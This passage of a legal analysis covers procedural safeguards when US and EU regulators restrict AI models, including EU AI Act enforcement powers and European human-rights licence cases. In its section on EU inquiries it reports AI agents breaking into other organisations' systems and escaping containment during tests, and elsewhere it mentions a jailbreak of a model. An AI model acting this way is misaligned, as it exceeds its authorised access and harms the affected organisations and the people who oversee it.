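When officials decide first and a judge then reviews the decision, the judge usually asks whether it was "arbitrary and capricious". A decision is arbitrary and capricious if the officials relied on factors Congress did not intend them to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts their evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expert judgment. The developer has the burden of showing this.

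A judge normally reviews only the record officials had when they decided. A hearing is therefore useful even to a developer that expects to lose, because its test results become part of the record. The rule also makes explanations offered after the decision suspect. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he described only the risk in updates. Lin treated the change, along with the rushed paperwork, as a sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

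Requiring specific findings gives a judge more to check. Hegseth had to find that no milder measure was available. He stated this several times, but nothing in the record discussed any milder measure, and Lin held that repeating the words did not satisfy the statute. Katsas accepted the same finding under section 4713, so such a requirement works only if the statute makes officials name the alternatives they considered.

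Courts also usually review only final decisions. Besides the Pentagon, Lin ruled against eight agencies that had ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products. She ruled for five others, including Commerce and NASA, because the record did not show that they had taken more than provisional steps. Officials could avoid review by calling a long suspension interim, so a statute should treat any order that takes a model off the market as final from the first day.

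### Stays and what a win restores

For a developer whose model will soon be obsolete, the most important ruling may be the early one on whether to put the regulator's order on hold until the case ends. The judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and how a delay would affect the regulator and the public.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days later. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same, although it accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war. The same three judges who later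 decided the case issued the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), so Henderson's later dissent does not mean that she would have suspended the designation.

The court expedited the case but still took 200 days from the first filing to judgment. The FRONTIER Act's first two orders could last at most 135 days together, so a developer might win its case only after they had expired. A losing developer would also suffer more than Anthropic did, because its harm would not be "contained" to one group of customers. But officials would be claiming a danger to the public, and many judges would hesitate to put a model back on sale while they studied the evidence.

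A developer that wins in court may still not get its licence back. Courts sometimes send a faulty decision back to the agency to redo, and leave it in force in the meantime instead of cancelling it (vacatur). This happened to Hesai, which won its case but stayed on the list. The choice depends on how serious the error was and how much disruption cancellation would cause. An agency that broke only procedural rules has a good chance of keeping its order in force.

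Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation because it was wrong in substance as well as procedure. She also granted an injunction, because cancelling the designation alone would not have stopped agencies from following Trump's post. But she did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and a court that restored a licence would likewise leave customers free not to buy. Over a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm before her first ruling.

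Her ruling did not lift the other designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government only had to win once. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advised defence contractors to keep treating the surviving order as binding. An AI statute could prevent such split outcomes by sending every federal order against the same model to one court. It could also stop officials from reusing a factual claim under one statute after a court had rejected it under another.

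### Whether model weights are speech

A developer that publishes its weights might argue that it deserves stronger protection because a licence to publish them is a licence to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which involved a Baltimore cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, the Supreme Court held that a censorship board must itself go to court and prove its case. The board may hold a film back only briefly before then, and the court must rule promptly. In 1971 the Court set time limits for obscene pictures seized by customs, giving officials 14 days to start a case and 60 more to finish it.

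The closest precedent for AI concerned export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program on the internet. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held, by two votes to one, that the code was speech and that the licensing system lacked Freedman's safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling is therefore not binding, though a developer can still use its reasoning.

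The government has good answers. Programmers read source code to learn from it, but nobody reads billions of numerical weights that way. Courts have also let Congress restrict code because of what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, though it agreed that the program was partly speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that permit systems that ignore the content of speech do not need all of Freedman's safeguards. A rule about a model's ability to write cyberattacks arguably regulates function, but a rule about the opinions it expresses plainly does not.

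The argument is strongest for a developer that releases its weights for anyone to study, and weaker for one that, like Anthropic, sells access to a model on its own servers. But Congress could adopt the safeguards without deciding whether weights are speech. Officials who suspended a model would have to file a case within 14 days and prove the danger to a judge, or the order would lapse. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act instead leaves it to the developer to ask for a hearing.

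## Procedure when the European Commission restricts a model

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, a regulator normally has to offer a developer a hearing before restricting its model, even if the developer does not ask for one. The Act is the only major law in force that lets a regulator order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Companies do not need a licence to sell such a model in the EU, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, has none to revoke. But a developer ordered to withdraw its model would lose about as much as one whose licence had been revoked.

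The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By early December it had questioned dozens of companies but had not ordered any model off the market.

### From questions to a recall

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information from a developer under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, provided that it gives its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the response does not settle whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. *Article 92* requires the office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before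 testing, and to give reasons when it requests access to the model.

The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission demand a model's weights and every kind of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the testers' work, which makes it harder for the developer to train its next model on the regulator's questions. A developer that doubts an outside expert's independence can object in writing. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

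The power to stop a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission therefore needs an evaluation before it can ask for a better safety filter on this ground, but the text does not require one before a recall. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Joel Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate from questions to evaluations to measures, the most extreme of which is removal from the market. Using them in that order is sensible, and EU judges would expect the Commission to choose the mildest measure that works. But a drafter who copies Article 93 should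 also require an evaluation before a recall.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but the developer has no right to one. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

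The developer would at least get a formal decision closing the matter, unlike Anthropic in June. The Commission could still reopen a fining case if the developer broke its commitments or the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

Although the Act calls these measures requests, a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* but left Articles 92, 93 and 101 unchanged.

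### Ten working days to answer

The developer's right to a hearing comes from a one-sentence provision, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, which takes it from an older law on checking ordinary products such as toys and machinery. Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires the authority to state the "exact grounds" for any measure, send the decision to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before deciding, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to be heard.

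The authority can skip that step if health, safety or another public interest that the law protects makes the matter too urgent. It must hear the company "as soon as possible thereafter" and review its decision promptly.

Article 18's fixed minimum of ten working days is firmer than section 558(c) of the US Administrative Procedure Act or the FRONTIER Act, neither of which sets a minimum notice period. But Article 18 sets no deadline for the hearing that follows an urgent decision, when a deadline would help the developer most because its model is already off the market. The official who reviews the urgent decision also works for the authority that made it. Article 18 gives the company time to argue its case but, unlike section 558(c), no right to keep selling if it corrects the fault.

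Article 94 applies these rights *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes). Article 18 covers a "measure, decision or order", while Article 93 refers to a "request", so the Commission might argue that a request to withdraw a model does not trigger the ten-day period. That reading is weak because it would leave Article 94 with very little effect.

### Urgent orders and access to the file

The procedural rules of July 2026 also let the Commission issue interim orders before it opens a case, including orders that keep a model off the market. It must find that there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and that, on a first look at the evidence, the developer has broken the Act. The rules set no expiry date for these orders, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse within 45 days. They also do not mention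 a hearing, although Article 18 should entitle the developer to one soon after the order.

A developer could also question whether the Commission was entitled to write this rule. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a power to ban a model temporarily is hard to describe as either. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it have a model withdrawn, so the new rule only allows it to act sooner. But it would have to explain why the lawmakers wrote "request" in Article 93 if they meant to let it give orders.

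Developers have much better procedural rights when the Commission wants to fine them. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions if they promise not to disclose it.

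Like Britain's special advocates, these outside experts cannot discuss what they see with the developer's engineers, although in this procedure the developer chooses them. They have one week to ask for a version of the material they can show the developer, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

A developer facing a €15 million fine has procedural rights, including access to the Commission's file, that do not expressly apply to a request to withdraw a model. A developer about to lose its main product in Europe through such a request has to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file.

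EU courts also review fines and withdrawals differently. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer that challenges a withdrawal must bring an ordinary action for annulment, normally within two months, and the judges decide only whether the measure was lawful. The measure stays in force in the meantime unless they suspend it.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first serious use of its powers concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems, days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies briefed the Commission privately before going public.

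The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

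OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. According to a Euronews report described by Ana Maria Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Risto Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

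KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the replies to 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

More than four months after the disclosures, the Commission was still asking questions, the mildest of its powers. It had no enforcement powers until August, and it has few staff. Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

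Several campaign groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to follow up with the full range of powers, up to removal from the market. Removal would be a poor remedy for these incidents because the companies failed to contain models during tests, and withdrawing their products from Europe would not improve containment. The Commission could instead seek binding commitments on how the companies isolate and monitor models under test.

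### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". On that reading, the rules do not cover a model that its developer has never released, however much harm it does during a test.

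A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this a broad interpretation that could lead to litigation. People familiar with the Commission's plans made a different argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them.

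The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the text, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and nobody supplied OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The argument from Article 55 is better, but it applies only to a model that meets the definition. The Commission therefore has a good case over the released OpenAI model involved in that break-in and a weak case over the unreleased one.

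Even if the Commission won on both points, it could not withdraw from the market a model that was not for sale. European drafters who wanted the law to cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does, would have to narrow the exemption and add a power to stop tests.

### Three lost licences before the European Court of Human Rights

Human-rights law also limits the Commission's powers. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member state. It does not bind the EU itself, but the EU's Charter gives the rights it shares with the Convention the same meaning, so EU judges closely follow the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. The most important protections for a company that loses a licence are Article 6, which guarantees a fair hearing before an independent court in disputes over civil rights, and Article 1 of the first protocol, which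 protects "possessions".

A Swedish company ran a restaurant, Le Cardinal, that was licensed to serve alcohol. After a tax audit found discrepancies in its accounts of alcohol sales, the county authorities revoked the licence and the restaurant closed. In *Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989), the judges held that the company's economic interest in running the restaurant was a possession, because the business depended on the licence.

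This approach protects more companies than the US test in *Board of Regents v. Roth*, which requires a legal entitlement to keep the licence. A European developer with a valuable business may be protected even if its permission was insecure. But the protection is weaker in substance. The judges accepted that revocation had placed a heavy burden on the company, and still upheld it as a proportionate way to control the sale of alcohol. Sweden lost on a separate point, because the company could not challenge the revocation in court. The company had a right to that review even though the revocation was justified.

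Bulgaria's central bank revoked a commercial bank's licence in November 1997 after deciding that the bank was insolvent. It gave the bank no chance to comment, and the law allowed no appeal. The courts that then wound the bank up treated the finding of insolvency as binding. The commercial bank's representatives in court depended on the central bank, which was the opposing party.

In *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that the bank had not had a fair hearing. It also found that revoking the bank's licence violated its property rights, because a revocation without any safeguard against arbitrary decisions is not lawful under the Convention, even if a statute permits it. The Court accepted that regulators in a banking crisis may have to act without warning, but it was not persuaded that this had been necessary here or that it excused the lack of any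 later challenge. An AI regulator that urgently suspends a model is in a similar position, and a court that simply adopts the regulator's technical finding would repeat the Bulgarian courts' mistake.

The Moldovan case shows how a small fault can become a pretext. Megadat.com, the country's largest internet provider, moved its head office and told the tax authorities, but did not ask the telecommunications regulator to change the address on its licences. In September 2003 the regulator wrote to 91 companies that had failed to report a new address or pay a fee, and gave them ten days to correct this. Megadat sent its documents, but the regulator invalidated its licences anyway. No other company on the list appears to have been treated so harshly. Megadat had to close and sell its assets.

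In *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008), the judges ruled for the company. They found that the sanction was out of proportion to a formal breach that had harmed nobody, that the regulator had contradicted its own letter, and that the Moldovan courts had not seriously examined the company's arguments. They also gave weight to the company being treated differently from its rivals. A developer in the same position should therefore collect evidence of how officials have treated its rivals. Anthropic's tests of other models in June were useful evidence of this kind.

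### The June facts under European rules

The Commission could not have ordered Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, because its enforcement powers began in August. The table compares what happened with the earliest dates on which the Commission could have acted without claiming urgency, had it held those powers and learned of Amazon's jailbreak on 12 June.

| Date in June 2026 | What the US Commerce Department did | Ordinary European procedure |
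|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 | Imposed the licence requirement at once | Commission sends Anthropic its exact grounds |
| Monday 15 | | The ten working days begin |
| Friday 26 | Let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again | Last day of the minimum period for Anthropic's reply |
| Monday 29 | | First working day on which the Commission could restrict the model |
| Tuesday 30 | Lifted the remaining controls | |

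The ten days would have covered the fortnight in which officials and Anthropic reviewed the jailbreak together, and customers would have kept Fable 5 during the review. However, a possibly dangerous flaw would have stayed open for those two weeks unless Anthropic had agreed to block the technique. Regulators could best have asked for that in a structured dialogue.

If the Commission had thought the jailbreak as serious as Sacks did, it could have claimed urgency and acted on the Friday. It would still have had to put its exact grounds in writing, tell Anthropic how to challenge the measure and hear the company as soon as possible. Anthropic's engineers were meeting US officials almost daily, so a hearing within the first week would have been feasible. To issue an interim order, the Commission would also have needed to identify a breach of the Act, most plausibly a failure to reduce the risk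 of cyberattacks. Anthropic could have answered that charge directly with its tests on other models.

Lutnick's written reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, would have been a poor basis for Commission action because the AI Act does not apply to national security, which the EU leaves to its member states. The Commission would have had to rely on the jailbreak itself, and Anthropic would have been answering that accusation in writing while trying to fix the jailbreak.

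A European order would also have been easier to obey. It would have covered the EU market, so Anthropic could have closed the model to customers there without checking anyone's nationality. Legion LegalTech's staff in Canada could have kept using it.
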